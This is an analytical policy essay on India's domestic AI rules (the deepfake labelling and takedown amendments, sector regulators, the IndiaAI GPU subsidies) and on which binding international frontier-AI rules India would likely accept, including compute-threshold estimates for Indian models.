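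It is unclear whose preference the March advisory expressed. One official suggested to Mohanty and Sahu that it resulted from another agency's influence and was not MeitY's idea.

The second change was less abrupt than the eleven months suggest. Vaishnaw said in June 2026 that India might need a new legal framework for AI, and on 3 July Krishnan said the time had probably come to look at separate legislation, according to The Pioneer's *Time has come for separate AI law, says IT Secretary* (2026). These statements gave three months' warning of the October announcement.

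Some of India's choices also deserve more weight than others. In *Signaling Foreign Policy Interests*, Fearon (1997) distinguished two ways leaders can make other countries believe them. They can tie their hands, by making a commitment they would suffer politically for breaking, or sink costs, by spending money up front, for example on mobilising troops. An insincere government would hesitate to send either of these costly signals, but could easily send one that required no spending and carried no political risk.

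In Fearon's model, leaders never bluff with costly signals, and they do better on average by tying their hands. He admitted that real leaders do not always follow this logic. Fearon was writing about international crises, but Martin (2010), in *International Institutions*, discussed the same distinction for institutions that states join. India did not make its domestic AI choices mainly to send messages abroad, but the distinction still helps, because a choice that required the government to give something up is better evidence of its preferences than one that did not.

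| Choice | What it cost the government | Signal |
|---|---|---|
| Statement of April 2023 that it was not considering a law | Almost nothing | Cheap |
| Permission requirement, 1 March 2024 | Anger from founders and foreign companies | Potentially costly, but dropped when the cost became clear |
| Revised advisory, 15 March 2024 | Some embarrassment | Mostly cheap |
| 2025 guidelines | Two years of committee work, but no new legal duties | Mostly cheap |
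| Rules on synthetic content, February 2026 | Enforcement work and the risk of lawsuits | Costly, but about content |
| Spending on Indian models and computing power | About $1.3 billion budgeted over five years | Costly (sunk costs) |
| Promotion of the Indian approach abroad | Loss of face if India later copied the EU | Slightly costly (tied hands) |
| Promise of an AI law, October 2026 | Embarrassment if no bill appears | Fairly cheap so far |

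Most of the evidence for restraint is weak, because the 2025 guidelines committed the government to very little and it could abandon them without repealing anything. The promise of a law is not much stronger evidence against restraint, because MeitY has already missed its deadline for the consultation paper without obvious consequences. An Act that required pre-release testing would be much more reliable evidence than either.

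India's spending on AI is the best evidence for this view. Mohanty and Sahu put the IndiaAI Mission's initial budget at 10,300 crore rupees. Business Standard reported that by September 2025 the government had 38,000 graphics processors available, against a target of 10,000. A government that has spent this much to create Indian developers will be reluctant to let a treaty handicap them. The spending shows that India wants an AI industry, but it doesn't show that India would reject every rule on the most powerful models, few of which are Indian.

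### A lasting preference behind the changes

Defenders of the view can reply that India has changed its instruments more than its aims. Since 2023 ministers have kept saying they want to encourage innovation and step in when a particular harm becomes serious. Krishnan said in January 2026 that the government was ready to regulate "certain specific aspects" of AI but not too early. Just before the February summit he called the government's approach "innovation-first" while promising to regulate swiftly if necessary, according to Business Standard's *AI must remain human-centric, inclusive*. In July he said he and Vaishnaw had always intended to look at regulation "when the time is right", The Pioneer reported.

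On this account, the October announcement came from the same preference, applied to greater risks.

This is a good answer to the instability objection, but it weakens the original view. A government that prefers innovation and intervenes when necessary could accept or refuse almost any treaty, depending on what it considers necessary. So far, India's government has acted most firmly on harms that were already visible, such as deepfakes. If that continues, India will probably be fairly willing to accept incident reporting, which deals with things that have gone wrong, and much more reluctant to accept licensing meant to prevent a disaster that has never happened. Krishnan's remark in October about existential risks is the main sign that this may be changing.

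## The view that India resists outside control, not regulation

India's ministers praise light-touch regulation, yet they give platforms three hours to delete an unlawful video. These positions are consistent if the government has little objection to regulation as long as it writes the rules, chooses the regulator and can revise the rules later. On this view, Indian officials would object to a binding international rule on frontier AI mainly because others would control it, and they might accept quite strict duties if India had a real say.

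The March advisory is some evidence for this view, because a government averse to burdening AI companies would not have required them to get permission before launching untested models. The Internet Governance Project argued that restricting large platforms let the government "strategically exert control" over AI in India. It also pointed to officials' scrutiny of Netflix and Amazon Prime over content they considered vulgar. But MeitY dropped the permission requirement within two weeks, so the rules it has kept are better evidence.

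### The rules on synthetic content

MeitY's February 2026 amendment is India's firmest AI rule. It covers "synthetically generated information". *The Information Technology (Intermediary Guidelines and Digital Media Ethics Code) Amendment Rules*, a page on the government portal Vikaspedia, gives the official definition. The content must be audio, images or video created or altered with a computer so that it appears "real, authentic or true". It must also show a person or event in a way that people are likely to find indistinguishable from the real thing. An AI-generated video of a flood that never happened would meet both conditions, but a cartoon of a politician would not.

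*Regulating Artificially Generated Media* (Nanda, 2026) lists three exceptions: good-faith editing that does not distort the content, routine documents that do not amount to false records, and changes that only improve quality or accessibility. Removing background noise from a lecture is therefore exempt. MeitY's draft of October 2025 had no such exceptions and also covered text. The final version excludes text, although a written falsehood can still be unlawful under other laws, as Mondaq's *AI And Accountability* explains.

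Suppose someone uses an AI video generator to show the doctor in Pune standing in court while a judge convicts her. The company that runs the generator should already have taken reasonable technical measures to prevent this. JSA's *Amendments to the 2021 intermediary rules* (2026) sets out the four kinds of synthetic content that such companies must not let users make or share:

- sexual abuse material, intimate images without consent, and other obscene or privacy-invading content
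- false documents and electronic records
- content relating to the preparation or procurement of explosives, arms or ammunition
- false depictions of a person or event that are likely to deceive.

The fake trial belongs in the last group, so a label would not make it lawful.

The generator's operator must prominently label everything else that meets the definition, such as an advertisement with a realistic but invented doctor. Audio needs a spoken notice at the start instead. Where technically feasible, the operator must also embed permanent metadata with a unique identifier for the tool. It must not let users remove the label, notice or metadata. The draft rules would have required the label to cover at least 10 percent of the picture. MeitY dropped that minimum after an industry association called the draft too rigid, according to Mint's *Centre amends IT rules, mandates AI labels, cuts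 deepfake takedown time* (2026).

If the forger uploads the video to a social network with more than five million users in India, the network must first ask the forger whether it is synthetic, then check the answer by technical means and label the video if it confirms that it is synthetic. Once the video is online, the removal deadlines apply.

| What the platform receives | Old deadline | New deadline |
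|---|---|---|
| Court order or reasoned government notice | 36 hours | 3 hours |
| Complaint about nudity, sexual acts, impersonation or morphed images | 24 hours | 2 hours |
| Certain other requests to remove prohibited content | 72 hours | 36 hours |
| Any other user complaint | 15 days | 7 days |

The doctor could complain of impersonation and expect the video to be removed within two hours. JSA says this deadline applies to law-enforcement requests, but Vikaspedia and Mint say it applies to complaints.

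The amendment sets no fines. A large platform that knowingly permits or promotes unlawful synthetic content, or knowingly fails to act on it, counts as having failed in its due diligence and risks losing its safe harbour. The forger could lose the account and face prosecution under other laws. The platform might also have to give the forger's name to the doctor. Nanda objects that no judge or official has to approve this disclosure, and that people could use it to harass critics. The disclosure must be "in accordance with applicable law", but the clause doesn't assign anyone to check that it is.

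Nanda also doubts that the amendment fits the IT Act. Parliament gave safe harbour to services that do not select or modify what they carry, but MeitY now requires them to screen it. The ministry tried to resolve this conflict with a new rule that lets platforms remove content without losing their protection. A court may have to decide whether that rule is valid, given that the Act suggests the opposite. But the amendment has much more legal support than the March advisory did, because MeitY made it under a power that Parliament had granted.

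It is hard to tell how strictly the authorities enforce the deadlines. Meta restricted 5.44 million posts and accounts in India in the first half of 2026 for alleged violations of local law, compared with about 41,400 in the previous six months, Hindustan Times reported. Over the same period, requests to Google rose only from 2,483 to 4,006. Neither company says how many cases came under the three-hour rule, but the shorter deadline alone probably doesn't explain Meta's 130-fold rise. Indian courts also limit the government's power. In October the Punjab and Haryana High Court cancelled a notice that had led Meta to block a news company's page, because the officer who issued it was too junior.

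The government has kept pressing platforms since then. Mondaq's *Is Meta Still Just An Intermediary?* reports that government sources argued in September that Meta should count as a "service provider" because its algorithms determine what people see. Indian law has no such category of liability. Hindustan Times' *Centre asks OTT platforms, news sites to time-stamp visuals* (2026) reported that on 2 November the information and broadcasting ministry, which Vaishnaw also heads, told intermediaries to pay "particular attention" to the synthetic-content rules.

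### Binding orders by letter

Draft Rule 3(4) reveals more about who the government thinks should decide. According to Human Rights Watch's *India proposed rules to expand online censorship* (2026), platforms currently must obey court orders and formal notices, while the draft would make advisories and other executive instructions binding.

SFLC.in, an Indian digital rights group, objects that the draft rule would let the executive make law without oversight, because advisories, unlike rules made under the IT Act, do not go before Parliament for thirty days. The group adds that an advisory like the one on AI models would become binding if MeitY issued it after the rule took effect. The ministry could then repeat its demand that platforms seek permission and threaten to remove safe harbour from any that refused. It would still have to persuade a court that the demand clarified an existing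 duty, which would be difficult.

This supports a narrower version of the view, that the executive wants to keep its discretion. A ministry that would rather not wait for Parliament might dislike any fixed international rule, even one that Indian diplomats helped write.

### What the sector regulators have done

The synthetic-content rules are about speech. Other regulators deal with AI as a source of financial loss or technical failure. A review of the 2025 guidelines in Mint (2026), by a fellow at the Observer Research Foundation, a Delhi think tank, lists these regulators' main measures.

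The securities regulator, SEBI, has gone furthest. In April 2026 it made its framework for retail algorithmic trading apply to all stockbrokers. The framework is only partly an AI rule, because a trading algorithm can be as simple as an instruction to sell when a share falls below 100 rupees.

The Reserve Bank published draft guidelines on model risk management in June. Model risk is the danger that a bank will make bad decisions because a model is wrong or because staff misuse it. The final guidelines could help self-employed people like the tailor in Nagpur, since a bank that had to check its credit model properly might notice that the model misjudged them.

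The telecom regulator's guidelines of 30 October are also in draft. They propose risk assessments and human oversight, besides the duties on accountability and reporting. The insurance regulator has only set up a group to study the subject. New consumer protection rules on algorithmic rankings, misleading search results and sponsored listings are due to take effect in January 2027.

Speaking to Hindustan Times, a MeitY official cited the Reserve Bank and SEBI as examples. The official was right about SEBI, but the Reserve Bank's main measure of 2026 is not yet binding.

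Sorted by what they target, the measures look like this.

| Target | Binding and in force | Draft or not yet in force |
|---|---|---|
| Training | None specific to AI | None |
| Release | None since MeitY dropped the permission requirement | None, though officials have discussed vetting |
| Use | SEBI's trading framework; six-hour reporting of cyberattacks | Reserve Bank and telecom guidelines; consumer rules on rankings |
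| Content | Synthetic-content rules of February 2026 | Draft Rule 3(4), where an advisory concerns content |

India's binding duties apply to content and use. The closest to a release rule is the requirement that companies offering image, voice and video generators have safeguards. A company that launched a generator without any would be in breach even before anyone made a deepfake with it. But companies do not have to show the government their safeguards or wait for approval before launching.

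The pattern shows that the government is willing to regulate, but not that sovereignty explains the gaps. A government with no strong feelings about outside control could easily have produced the same pattern. SEBI has power over stockbrokers and MeitY over platforms, but no Indian regulator has power over developers as such. Deepfakes and bad loans also happen in India, whereas foreign companies train most of the leading models elsewhere.

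### Krishnan on strategic autonomy

Krishnan's remarks to reporters on 8 October 2026 are better evidence about outside control. He warned that proprietary models carried the risk of "learning at the cost of our data", according to Financial Express. If a hospital in Chennai, for example, sends patient records to a foreign chatbot, the records leave India, and the developer may also use them to improve a product that it then sells back to Indian hospitals. The hospital can avoid both problems by running an open-weight model on its own machines.

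Krishnan said the government also wanted to develop the whole "AI technology stack" in India, from computing capacity and data to models and applications. He wanted to preserve "strategic autonomy", an established term in Indian foreign policy for making decisions without depending on any one power. He said India was an open country and needed "a judicious mix", and he did not propose shutting out foreign models.

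India is a long way from this kind of autonomy. The government hoped to have roughly 100,000 graphics processors by the end of 2026, but Financial Express points out that the country still relies on processors from abroad. Buying more of them gives India more computing capacity but does not make it less dependent on the countries and companies that supply them.

Krishnan was talking about dependence on suppliers, not on treaties. A company can change its terms or withdraw a model without asking India, whereas a treaty could give India a vote. Someone with his concerns might even welcome a treaty that guaranteed access to the best models. But his remarks suggest that if open-weight models are how India keeps control of its data, its negotiators will probably resist any rule that stops developers from publishing weights, even if the safety case is strong.

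### The nuclear comparison

Vaishnaw came closer to describing an international rule on 23 October. He argued that "the physical boundaries do not exist" in the digital world, so no country could regulate AI alone. Hindustan Times reported that he offered the nuclear industry as a template because countries had agreed together on the principles that govern it. The newspaper paraphrased this part of the speech, so the word "industry" may not be his.

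The comparison is ambiguous coming from an Indian minister. India never joined the Non-Proliferation Treaty, which Indian governments have long rejected as unequal. The treaty recognises only the five countries that tested a bomb before 1967 as nuclear-weapon states and bars all other members from having nuclear weapons. India does let International Atomic Energy Agency inspectors check the reactors it has designated as civilian, but not its military facilities. Vaishnaw could have meant that AI needs inspections, that it needs principles giving no group of countries special status, or only that governments should talk.

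Judging by its nuclear history, India might accept outside checks on commercial AI models but insist on deciding which models count as commercial and on exempting military ones. This arrangement would still be useful to other governments, because companies rather than armies train most of the leading models. It would be less useful if India could avoid inspections by reclassifying models as military.

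### What India would accept and refuse

The view that India resists outside control, not regulation, is useful only if it leads to different expectations from the claim that India's restraint in regulating AI at home means it will resist binding international rules. One way to distinguish them is to compare how India responds to the same duty when India makes the decisions and when an outside body does.

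Suppose governments want developers to test their most capable models before release for the ability to break into banks' networks. In one version of this rule, all member countries write the standard together, each has one vote on changes, and each tests its own developers' models. In another, the five countries with the leading developers write the standard and issue the certificates, and all other countries have to accept both. An Indian developer would run the same tests at about the same cost under either version.

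India should dislike both versions about equally if it mainly wants to spare its developers the costs of regulation, but support the first and refuse the second if it mainly objects to outside control. A voluntary form of the second version would also help distinguish these motives. A government worried only about costs would have little reason to stay out, while one worried about status might refuse to endorse a standard that five other countries had written.

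The same reasoning applies to foreign laws. India had no vote on the EU's AI Act, so on this view its government would tolerate the Act less readily than a treaty with the same duties, even if both cost Indian companies the same amount.

Some proposals are harder to classify. A compute threshold is equal on paper because it covers any developer who exceeds it. But if a treaty froze training above a certain size and let existing models stay in use, companies already past the limit would keep their advantage, and an Indian company two years behind could never catch up. Indian officials would very likely compare this with the Non-Proliferation Treaty, even though the AI treaty would not name any privileged countries.

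India may also object less to privileges it would share. It has long sought a permanent seat on the UN Security Council. If India joined the five countries in the example, its government might find the arrangement much easier to defend. The claim that India refuses rules with privileged members is therefore probably too general. It is safer to say that India refuses rules that leave it outside the privileged group.

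"A real say" is vague as well. Indian officials could reject almost any treaty by saying they had not been consulted enough, and defenders of the view could count every rejection as evidence for it. The view is testable only if its defenders name the terms in advance, such as equal votes, the same thresholds for everyone and a right to carry out tests in India. If India got all of these and still refused, the view would be wrong.

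I expect India to reject rules made without it more reliably than it supports rules it helped make. Exclusion gives it a clear reason to refuse, but India may still find a rule too burdensome even if it had a say in writing it.

### Whether control of speech says anything about control of models

Most of the evidence that India regulates firmly comes from rules on what people may see and share. A government can have political reasons to control speech that are unrelated to AI safety. Human Rights Watch discusses the three-hour deadline as part of a wider expansion of censorship, and MeitY issued the March advisory soon after a chatbot embarrassed the prime minister. A critic can reasonably say that the government would have adopted the deepfake rules whatever it thought about models that can hack a power grid.

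The ban on synthetic content about explosives applies only to realistic audio, images and video, so it is very different from a rule on dangerous capabilities. It would cover a convincing fake of an army instructor explaining how to build a bomb. If a chatbot typed out the same instructions, they would be just as useful to a bomber, but the ban would not cover them, though another law might.

The skills needed are different too. An official can usually establish within hours that a video of a minister is fake. Judging whether a model could help an amateur attack a bank takes specialists, secure computers and access to the model, and India's AI Safety Institute is still getting started.

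Defenders of the view have two replies. First, the amendment also forces companies to change their products, by adding safeguards and permanent identifiers to generators. MeitY was willing to impose engineering costs on AI companies, although it dropped the fixed-size label requirement when they complained. Second, the rules for stockbrokers, banks and telecom companies have little to do with speech. A telecom regulator that wants companies to report AI failures is worried about networks, not criticism of the government.

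Few of these rules are in force, which weakens the second reply. The main exception is SEBI's framework, but it governs automated trading, which raises few of the questions that a frontier model does. The objection therefore largely succeeds against the claim that India's domestic record makes it likely to accept frontier rules. It is less effective against the claim that India cares who decides, which rests more on Krishnan's remarks, draft Rule 3(4) and India's nuclear history than on its regulation of deepfakes.

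## The view that frontier rules would mainly bind other countries

India uses many more frontier models than it builds. On this view, a binding duty on the companies that train these models would mostly cost American and Chinese developers money, while also protecting Indian banks, hospitals and power companies. The government could therefore keep light-touch regulation at home and support strict rules abroad without contradicting itself.

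### Why strict rules might suit India

India relies heavily on advanced models that foreign companies control, according to *Inside India's Rs 10,372 crore AI push to reduce Silicon Valley reliance* (Financial Express, 2026). It also accounts for a significant share of global ChatGPT and Claude use, as Kanchwala noted in *Sarvam Bets Big On India's AI Future With Trillion-Parameter Model*. The World Bank report launched in New Delhi in October warned poorer countries about depending on a handful of firms, mainly American and Chinese, according to Hindustan Times.

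Suppose a cooperative bank in Kerala runs its accounts on twenty-year-old software, and an American company trains a model that can find flaws in that software. Officials told NDTV that any company operating in India has to follow Indian law (*India Weighs US-Style Frontier AI Safeguards As Government Prepares New Law*), but a criminal could use the model from anywhere. The agents that reached Indian systems in 2026 were still in testing, so it hardly mattered whether their developers had customers in India. A treaty could oblige the American government to make the company test its model before release, which would make the bank safer without adding paperwork for Indian companies.

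Officials seem to have this kind of danger in mind. Business Standard's *Rethink on safe harbour rules for AI models and tools* says that two government committees want the new framework to start with sectors such as finance and public services, amid reports that models like Anthropic's Mythos can find bugs in old banking software. One official rejected the argument that developers only provide a tool and so are not responsible for what it generates.

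The same committees want the government to set up the AI Safety Institute sooner, partly to speed up India's access to these models. With Mythos, the Kerala bank's security team might find the flaws before a criminal does, and a rule that delayed the model's release would also delay that work. The American restrictions of June 2026 are evidence that another government can easily limit models that Indians depend on. A strict treaty could therefore disadvantage India even if it covered no Indian developer.

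### How far Indian models are from the thresholds

Whether a frontier rule covers Indian developers depends largely on where it sets its compute threshold. The EU's AI Act presumes that a model trained with more than 10^25 FLOP poses systemic risk. California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, in force since January 2026, sets its threshold at 10^26 FLOP and reserves its heaviest duties for developers with annual revenue above $500 million. New York's RAISE Act also uses 10^26 FLOP and takes effect on 1 January 2027.

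Developers rarely publish their training compute, but there is a standard way to estimate it:

training compute ≈ 6 × active parameters × training tokens

A token is a word or part of a word. For each token, the computer does about two operations per parameter to make a prediction and about four more to work out how to correct the parameter, for a total of about six. Many recent models are "mixtures of experts", which use only some of their parameters for each token, so only those parameters count toward the total.

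The largest Indian language model with published figures is Sarvam-105B, from the Bengaluru start-up Sarvam AI. The model's documentation, *Sarvam-105B*, lists 105 billion parameters, of which 10.3 billion are active. The company's *Open-Sourcing Sarvam 30B and 105B* reports that it was trained on 12 trillion tokens. Its estimated training compute is therefore 6 × 10.3 billion × 12 trillion, or about 7.4 × 10^23 FLOP.

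| Model | Active parameters | Training tokens | Estimated compute (FLOP) | Gap to 10^25 | Gap to 10^26 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sarvam-30B | 2.4 billion | 16 trillion | 2.3 × 10^23 | 43 times | 434 times |
| Sarvam-105B | 10.3 billion | 12 trillion | 7.4 × 10^23 | 13 times | 135 times |
| EKA-1 | 26 billion, if all are active | 7.5 trillion | 1.2 × 10^24 | 9 times | 85 times |

EKA-1, which MeitY unveiled in November 2026, has 26 billion parameters, about a quarter as many as Sarvam-105B, but may have taken more compute to train. That depends on whether it uses all its parameters for every token, which Financial Express did not report.

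These estimates leave out compute used after the main training run. Sarvam AI used reinforcement learning, in which a model practises tasks and learns from its scores, and both the EU and California count this kind of later training. But to reach 10^25 operations, Sarvam AI would have had to use more than twelve times as much compute for later training as for the main run, which is very unlikely.

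Independent tests also place the model well behind the frontier. In Artificial Analysis' *Sarvam 105B and Sarvam 30B* (2026), the larger model scored 18 on a general index, while four open-weight models of similar size scored between 22 and 33. It completed 1.5 percent of a set of hard coding and command-line tasks, compared with 20.5 percent for one of those four, the Chinese model GLM-4.5-Air. An AI agent would need some of the same skills to hack into a bank. Sarvam AI's own benchmarks are more favorable, but according to Kanchwala's *India’s Sarvam AI Launches Upgraded 105B Model*, even in November the company placed an upgraded version in the "Flash-Lite" class of small, cheap models.

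So the view is right that the main frontier thresholds currently cover no known Indian model. But the European Commission's guidelines treat a language model as general-purpose if it was trained with more than roughly 10^23 FLOP, and both Sarvam models exceed that. If Sarvam AI offers them in Europe, it probably already has to meet the AI Act's basic duties, such as publishing a summary of its training data, though not the extra duties for systemic risk.

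### What the subsidised GPU pool could do

The government is paying to close the gap. Under the IndiaAI Mission, private companies supply graphics processors (GPUs) at agreed prices, and the government subsidises approved users. Bidders offered 18,693 GPUs in the first round, according to MeitY's *Current Status of AI Hardware Infrastructure* (2025). A second round brought the total to 34,333, according to the government's e-governance division (NeGD, 2025). By June 2026 the total had passed 45,000, according to The Tribune's *Indias data centre capacity grows over four-fold to 1,575 MW since 2020* (2026).

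If all 45,000 chips trained one model together, each at 4 × 10^14 FLOP per second, they would do 1.8 × 10^19 FLOP per second, or about 1.6 × 10^24 a day. They would reach 10^25 FLOP in about 6 days and 10^26 in about 64. The assumed speed per chip is about 40 percent of the advertised maximum for Nvidia's H100, the most common chip in the first round, and is reasonable for a large training run.

India could not do this, for three reasons. First, the chips differ in make and power. About 69 percent of those in the first round were Nvidia H100s, judging by Business Standard's figures, but the pool also includes processors from AMD, Intel, Amazon and Google. IndiaAI's list shows that one supplier, E2E Networks, offers five types of Nvidia chip, from powerful H200s to small L4s that are better suited to running models than to training them. Software written for one maker's chips often needs changes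 to run on another's, and the slowest chips can hold up the rest.

Second, the chips are spread across many companies. Business Standard's *Successful GPU bidders likely to offer compute capacity to global firms* (2026) reports 14 successful bidders. Chips training the same model have to exchange results constantly, which is much easier in one building with a very fast network than between data centres in different cities.

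Third, many projects share the chips. The government had approved 237 for subsidised computing by August 2026, with a total of 9.3 million GPU hours, according to Asianet Newsable's *IndiaAI Mission*. At the speed assumed above, those hours add up to about 1.3 × 10^25 FLOP, enough for only one training run at the EU's threshold.

Sarvam AI's allotment is a better guide to what one company could do. The Hans India's *Sarvam AI launches 30B and 105B models, claims edge over global rivals* reports that the company secured 4,096 H100s from a single provider, Yotta Data Services, and nearly 99 crore rupees (990 million) in subsidies. If these chips ran at the same speed, they would reach 10^25 FLOP in about 71 days and 10^26 in about 706.

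The subsidy also gives a rough idea of how much GPU time Sarvam AI had. Kanchwala reported that the company's co-founder, Pratyush Kumar, said supported start-ups got a 40 percent discount. MeitY put the average price of a high-precision GPU at 150 rupees an hour, so the discount would be worth about 60 rupees an hour. At that rate, 99 crore rupees would have subsidised about 16.5 million GPU hours, and a run of 10^25 FLOP would take about 7 million. Sarvam AI's chips may have been priced differently, but the company already seems to have had enough computing time to cross the EU's threshold. It presumably spent much of that time on experiments, failed runs and data preparation, as developers normally do.

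This estimate is also well above the 9.3 million hours for all 237 projects, so that total probably leaves out the companies building foundation models.

### Why the same threshold could become restrictive

In July 2026 Sarvam AI promised a model with more than a trillion parameters within six months, Kanchwala reported. The company has not published enough to estimate the model's compute directly, but Sarvam-105B allows a rough estimate. If, like Sarvam-105B, the new model had a tenth of its parameters active and was trained on 12 trillion tokens, it would need about 7.2 × 10^24 FLOP. With 17 trillion tokens, it would cross the EU's threshold. A sparser design with 32 billion active parameters would need a third as much compute for the same number of tokens, and either design would stay far below 10^26 FLOP.

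Sarvam AI wants this model to be competitive in cybersecurity, among other fields. If it succeeds, the model could have a capability that pre-release tests are meant to find. The company has also announced an office in San Francisco, so California's law would likely be relevant to it once it trained a large enough model.

The single-cluster assumption may also become more realistic. In the latest GPU tender, Yotta alone proposed 17,000 of Nvidia's newer B300 chips, according to *Nine firms clear technical stage in IndiaAI GPU tender*. If each ran at only twice the speed assumed for the older chips, together they would reach 10^25 operations in about 9 days and 10^26 in about 85. Bidders have complained that rising costs and short contracts make such large investments hard to sustain, so Yotta may never install all of them. But Business Standard reported that the government now plans to guarantee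 the use of some GPUs for up to five years. That should make them easier to finance.

An Indian negotiator who looked only at Sarvam-105B would see a threshold of 10^25 FLOP as a rule for foreign companies, but the GPU tenders are reason to expect Indian companies to reach it within a few years, perhaps much sooner. If each new Sarvam model used ten times as much compute as the last, the second after Sarvam-105B would cross the EU's threshold and the third would cross California's, probably while a treaty was still in force.

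This leads to the objection that early rules entrench the leaders. The leading American companies built their first successful products before any frontier law existed, and used the revenue to pay for the next ones. A latecomer would have to meet the rules before it had earned anything. Suppose testing and securing a frontier model costs 50 crore rupees. That is about half of all the GPU subsidies Sarvam AI had received by February 2026, but a leading company with billions of dollars in revenue would barely notice it and might even welcome the rule.

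Officials expressed concern to NDTV about burdening start-ups. This is a domestic version of the same worry, though they did not accuse foreign companies of seeking an advantage.

The objection is fairly strong, but countries can design a rule to reduce the problem. They could copy California's revenue condition, so that a young company met only the lighter duties at first. They could also raise the threshold over time, and the European Commission can already adjust the EU's figure. Governments could pay for the tests. Developers keep finding ways to get the same performance from less compute, so an Indian company may be able to match today's frontier models without crossing a threshold based on older methods. That would help the company, but it would also make the threshold less useful for identifying dangerous models.

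None of this helps much with an outright limit on training compute, because raising more money would let a company pay for tests but not train a model that the treaty forbids.

### Data centres in India

A rule on foreign developers could also operate inside India, contrary to what this view assumes. A foreign company can train a model in an Indian data centre, and a treaty might well make the host country responsible for checking the computers.

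According to Business Standard, the successful GPU bidders are likely to offer capacity to global firms. *Democratising AI in India* (2026), a backgrounder from the government's Press Information Bureau (PIB), says Google is setting up a $15 billion AI hub in Visakhapatnam and Amazon is investing $8.3 billion in a data centre in Maharashtra. India had only about 3 percent of the world's data centre capacity in early 2026, but the government expects the country's cloud capacity to grow four- or fivefold by 2030.

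If governments agreed to inspect all training runs above 10^26 FLOP, Indian officials might therefore have to let inspectors into a data centre in Visakhapatnam even if no Indian company had ever trained a model that large. The company training the model would bear most of the cost, but the inspectors' presence could matter more than the cost to a government sensitive about outside control. India would be less exposed to a rule that applied only when a developer released a model.

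### Why open weights matter more to India

Krishnan and other officials favour open-weight models because an Indian organisation can run them without sending its data abroad. Financial Express reported that, at the launch of EKA-1, he said such models could run in "air-gapped environments", on computers with no connection to outside networks. He also said Indian businesses could use this kind of AI much more than they do now. The government's AIKosh repository held 331 models by July 2026, including Sarvam AI's.

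Much of the AI that Indians run is still foreign. Sarvam AI built its previous model, Sarvam-M, on Mistral Small, an open-weight model from France, and critics questioned whether the result counted as sovereign, according to Business Standard's *Why Sarvam's new 105B model marks a shift* (2026). The company responded by training Sarvam-105B from scratch, but it still used open-source models to filter the new models' training problems.

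It also sells access to open-weight models from several other developers, which it runs on its own GPUs in India. Critics complained that this had little to do with building Indian AI. According to Kanchwala, Kumar replied that many Indian companies need their data to stay in the country. A law firm in Delhi, for example, could use a leading open-weight model through this service without sending its clients' papers to California.

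A treaty that barred developers from publishing the weights of any model trained with more than 10^25 FLOP would not affect Sarvam-105B. But it would have stopped Meta from publishing the 405-billion-parameter Llama 3.1, an American open-weight model from 2024. Meta trained that model on about 15 trillion tokens, which took about 3.6 × 10^25 FLOP by the same formula. A threshold well above what Indian developers use can therefore still deny Indian users open-weight models from abroad.

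The damage would be gradual, because the law firm could keep using any model it already had. But that model would fall further behind the ones available only through foreign companies' servers, and the firm would eventually have to choose between using an outdated model and sending its papers abroad.

India also has something to gain from limits. Anyone who downloads a model can remove its safeguards, and CERT-In has already found criminals attacking Indian organisations with freely available agent tools. The government might accept a rule that delayed publication of the most dangerous models, for example until banks had fixed the flaws those models could find. A permanent ban would be much harder for it to accept, because it has no other cheap way to get highly capable AI while keeping Indian data in India.

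### What four kinds of rule would cost

The table assumes that rules on testing and open weights apply from 10^25 FLOP and that training is capped at 10^26 FLOP. Its entries are judgments based on the estimates above, because nobody has calculated these costs for India.

| Kind of rule | Indian developers today | Indian developers above the threshold | Indian users of foreign models |
|---|---|---|---|
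| Pre-release tests | Almost nothing | Moderate: fees, specialist staff and delay | Small to moderate: later access to new models |
| Incident reporting | Small: some record-keeping | Small | Almost nothing, and victims learn of break-ins |
| Limits on open-weight models | Small at first, then higher for those that build on foreign models | High: they could no longer publish their best models | High, and rising as the available models age |
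| Cap on training compute | Nothing | Very high: no larger model at any price | Moderate: foreign models improve more slowly |

Incident reporting fits the view best, because if foreign developers had to report incidents, Indian organisations would learn of break-ins they had not noticed. CERT-In would need staff to handle the reports. It has already started building expertise in AI security, publishing guidelines in November for auditing AI systems, as Mint noted.

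The view that frontier rules would mainly bind other countries is fairly accurate for pre-release tests, for now. The burden of these tests on Indian developers would depend on whether a company like Sarvam AI could have its model tested in India. The safety institute that officials mentioned to NDTV could perhaps run the tests. If other countries recognised its results, an Indian developer could avoid paying a foreign laboratory and waiting its turn there.

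The view that frontier rules would mainly bind other countries is mostly wrong for open-weight models. A rule on such models would formally apply to developers in the United States, China and France, but it would almost immediately affect Indian companies that wanted to keep their data in India.

The cap on training compute is the hardest rule to judge, because it doesn't restrict Indian developers today but could later restrict them more than any other rule. The government could easily accept the cap if it expected India to remain a customer, but it is backing 20 foundation models, chosen from 506 applications according to The Tribune, and wants roughly twice as many GPUs as it had in June 2026. Most of the 20 models will probably be too small ever to reach a cap of 10^26, but one company with serious ambitions would be enough to make the cap a political problem.

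India may not have a free choice about a cap, though, because it relies on imported GPUs. The government hopes to develop Indian chips, but according to Business Standard, Vaishnaw has said the plan for now is for chips that run models rather than train them. Indian developers will therefore probably need imported chips for training for years. The countries that control the supply could limit Indian training runs by attaching conditions to exports, whether or not India had signed a treaty. If Indian officials expected that, they might prefer a treaty cap they had helped negotiate.

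## India's record in international AI negotiations

India signed a non-binding declaration at every global AI summit from 2023 to early 2026. Twenty countries and the European Commission called for control of frontier models in September 2026, but India was not among them. The closest India has come to voting on a binding AI rule was in 2023, when it voted against a UN resolution on autonomous weapons.

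Signatures on voluntary texts are weak evidence, so the wording India accepted as host or chair matters more, as do the few times it stayed out or voted no.

### From the G20 to Paris

India chaired the G20 in 2023, and the group's leaders adopted the New Delhi declaration that September. They promised a "pro-innovation regulatory/governance approach" to AI that would maximise the benefits and take account of the risks. They also reaffirmed the G20's voluntary AI principles of 2019 and agreed to keep discussing international governance. The slash in "regulatory/governance" looks like a compromise between members that disagreed on whether to have AI laws.

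As chair, India had a lot of influence over the wording, and MeitY's committee took a similar position in the 2025 guidelines. But every member had to agree, including the EU, whose negotiators reached a deal on the AI Act three months later. Since the EU promised a pro-innovation approach and then passed a strict law, India's promise does not show that it would refuse one.

In November 2023 Britain hosted the first AI safety summit at Bletchley Park. India, represented by Chandrasekhar, the junior IT minister, signed the Bletchley Declaration along with the EU and 27 other countries, including the United States and China. The signatories accepted that the most capable models could cause "serious, even catastrophic, harm" and said that developers had a particular responsibility to test them. The declaration created no legal duties. It repeated the G20's sentence about a pro-innovation approach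 almost word for word, adding that the approach should be "proportionate".

India had therefore acknowledged catastrophic risks from frontier models two years before MeitY's committee wrote guidelines that place no specific duties on the models' developers. Signing had no visible effect on India's domestic rules, which is a good reason not to infer much from its later signatures.

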